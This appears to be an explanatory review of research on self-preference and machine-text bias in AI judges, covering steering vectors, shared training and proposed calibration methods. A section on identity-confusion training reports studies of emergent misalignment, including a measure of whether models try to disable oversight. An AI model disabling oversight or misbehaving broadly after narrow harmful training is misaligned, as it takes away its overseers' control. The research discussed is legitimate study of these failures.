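In the paper's main result, steering reduced undeserved self-preference by up to 97%. But the averaged vectors also reversed most of Llama's deserved choices of its own text, giving results much like those of a judge that always picks the competitor. They mostly replaced a bias toward Llama's text with a bias against it. Barzdukas and colleagues acknowledge that the vectors were unstable on correct verdicts, and suggest that self-preference may involve several directions.

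Suppose that 20 of 100 verdicts are undeserved self-preference, 50 are deserved self-preference and 30 are correct votes for the competitor. The judge is then right 80 times. Applying the averaged vector without labels would correct about 19 wrong verdicts but overturn about 50 right ones, leaving the judge right only 49 times. Preference training would correct about 10 and overturn about 8, leaving it right 82 times. By this measure, preference training did better than any of the vectors, although it corrected only half of the undeserved choices. Its figures may be too favorable, because the researchers describe training on all the examples of the three kinds and mention no separate test set.

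According to its figures, the warning changed none of the biased verdicts but nearly all of the correct ones, which is hard to explain. The last two entries for the warning may instead be shares of verdicts that stayed the same, in which case it had almost no effect. The figures for the optimized vector with labels are also doubtful because they show a similar pattern.

A larger problem is the standard used to decide which summary is better. When people checked 283 of the majority's decisions, they agreed with 80% overall but only 43.8% in the cases of supposedly undeserved self-preference. Llama had picked its own summary in all of those cases, so people sided with Llama in more than half of them. If the 97% reversal rate held whether or not people agreed with Llama, steering would correct about 42 of every 100 such verdicts and spoil about 55.

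Many of these summaries were probably close in quality, so uncertainty could explain part of the measured bias. Two members of the team, Roytburg and Bozoukov, later helped develop the control that replaces a judge's answer with another model's. Repeating the steering experiment with that control would show whether the vectors specifically reduce favoritism toward Llama's own text.

### Giving two models the same training

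Training can also reduce self-preference without targeting it. *Beyond the Surface* trained the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on the same 200,000 conversations from UltraChat, then had each model judge its own answers against the other's. The table gives each model's DBG score in percentage points, where zero means no self-preference.

| Version | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
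| Before the shared training | 10.5 | 2.1 |
| After the shared training | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Developers' own chat versions | 6.1 | 7.6 |

The paper's text attributes the first row to the developers' chat versions but soon afterward gives different figures for them, so the row probably belongs to the base models.

Both scores fell to well below those of the chat versions. The researchers suggest that shared data makes the models write and judge more alike. If so, the training may have narrowed the difference between the candidates more than it changed the judges. Two models with the same style are unlikely to favor their own text over each other's, but both could still prefer that style to a person's. This training is also rarely practical, because someone evaluating another company's chatbot can't retrain it to write like the judge.

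The same study doesn't establish that models that can't recognize themselves still prefer their own text. When base Llama 3.1 8B and its chat version judged each other's answers, the base model's score was 25.6 and the chat version's was 0.2. But a base model usually writes worse answers than its chat version, so guessing alone could produce a score as high as the base model's.

### Side effects of suppressing recognition

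In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also trained models in a way that removes self-recognition, though for a different purpose. They wanted to know whether a model's ability to recognize itself affects emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, begins to misbehave broadly.

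In their "identity confusion" training, the researchers showed a model 2,000 pairs of news summaries, asked which summary in each pair it had written, and marked one of the two as correct at random. This was meant to reduce self-recognition to chance. Qwen2.5-32B and Seed-OSS-36B became more misaligned with both this and the harmful training, in either order, than with the harmful training alone. OpenAI's safety checks rejected every version of GPT-4.1 that had both kinds of training, so the researchers couldn't measure misalignment in those versions.

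Training GPT-4.1 to recognize its own summaries had the opposite effect. When this training came before the harmful training, the model later did better on all four measures of misalignment, including whether it would try to disable oversight. None of the other preparatory tasks, such as learning correct medical advice, improved results on all four.

These results suggest that suppressing recognition in a judge could do harm, but they don't show how much. Tagade and colleagues tested identity confusion only in models that also received harmful training. Training on random answers may do damage whatever the question is, so a control trained on random answers to an unrelated question would help show whether identity matters. Tagade and colleagues also did not test how the confused models judged text. When Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 to answer the same kind of question at random,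 it could no longer compare summaries at all.

### Training away a taste for machine-written text

Even a method that completely stopped a judge from recognizing its own text would mainly remove the extra preference the judge gives that text over other models' text. In the product experiment by Laurito and colleagues, this extra preference was tiny compared with the preference for machine-written text that the models shared. Suppressing recognition would remove more only if the judges had been mistaking other models' text for their own.

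In a newer example, *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked human drafts of literature reviews first, but a Qwen judge gave them an Elo rating of 310 for overall usefulness and gave GPT-5.2's drafts 2,490. On the usual Elo scale, a gap this large means that the judge would pick GPT-5.2's draft over a human's almost every time. Qwen didn't write those drafts, so correct self-recognition can't explain its verdicts.

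To reduce such a preference, developers could train the judge on pairs of human and machine texts that people have compared without knowing the authors. Let p be the share of people who choose the machine's text and q the probability that the judge chooses it. Training would then minimize

$$-p\log q - (1-p)\log(1-q)$$

which is lowest when q equals p. For GPT-4's product descriptions, people's share was 0.36 and the models' was 0.89, which gives a penalty of 1.45. If the models matched people, the penalty would be 0.65.

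The choice of training pairs matters as much as the formula. If people preferred the human text in most pairs, the judge could learn to mark down anything that sounds like a chatbot, even when the machine-written text is better. The training set would need some pairs in which the two texts are equally good, and about as many pairs in which the machine-written text is clearly better as pairs in which the human text is.

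No published study seems to have trained a judge in this way, although Dai and colleagues proposed something related for search systems. Similar methods exist for other biases. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested models that predict which answer people will prefer, using pairs of answers that isolate one surface feature at a time. The models disagreed with most people in 39.4% of cases. The paper proposes adding training pairs in which the answer with the exaggerated feature loses. Using this method on machine-written style would risk the overcorrection just described, because the machine's text would lose in every added pair.

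*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) describes a safer design. The researchers add misleading cues to pairs of answers, check that the better answer is still better, and reward the judge for picking it. Developers could use machine-written style as the cue by having a model rewrite the better text in some pairs and the worse text in others. Style would then no longer help the judge predict which text should win, as long as the rewriting didn't change which one was better.

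The closest attempt to correct a judge's preference for machine text changes the judge's instructions, not the judge itself. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that model judges preferred machine-written sections of research papers to sections by human experts in 63.5–84.6% of cases. The preference reversed when the researchers optimized the scoring criteria on human-written sections. They use such criteria to train models to write more like experts, so it makes sense to treat the experts' text as the target. But a fair judge must also choose the machine's section when that section is better, and a judge using criteria optimized to favor human text might fail to do so.
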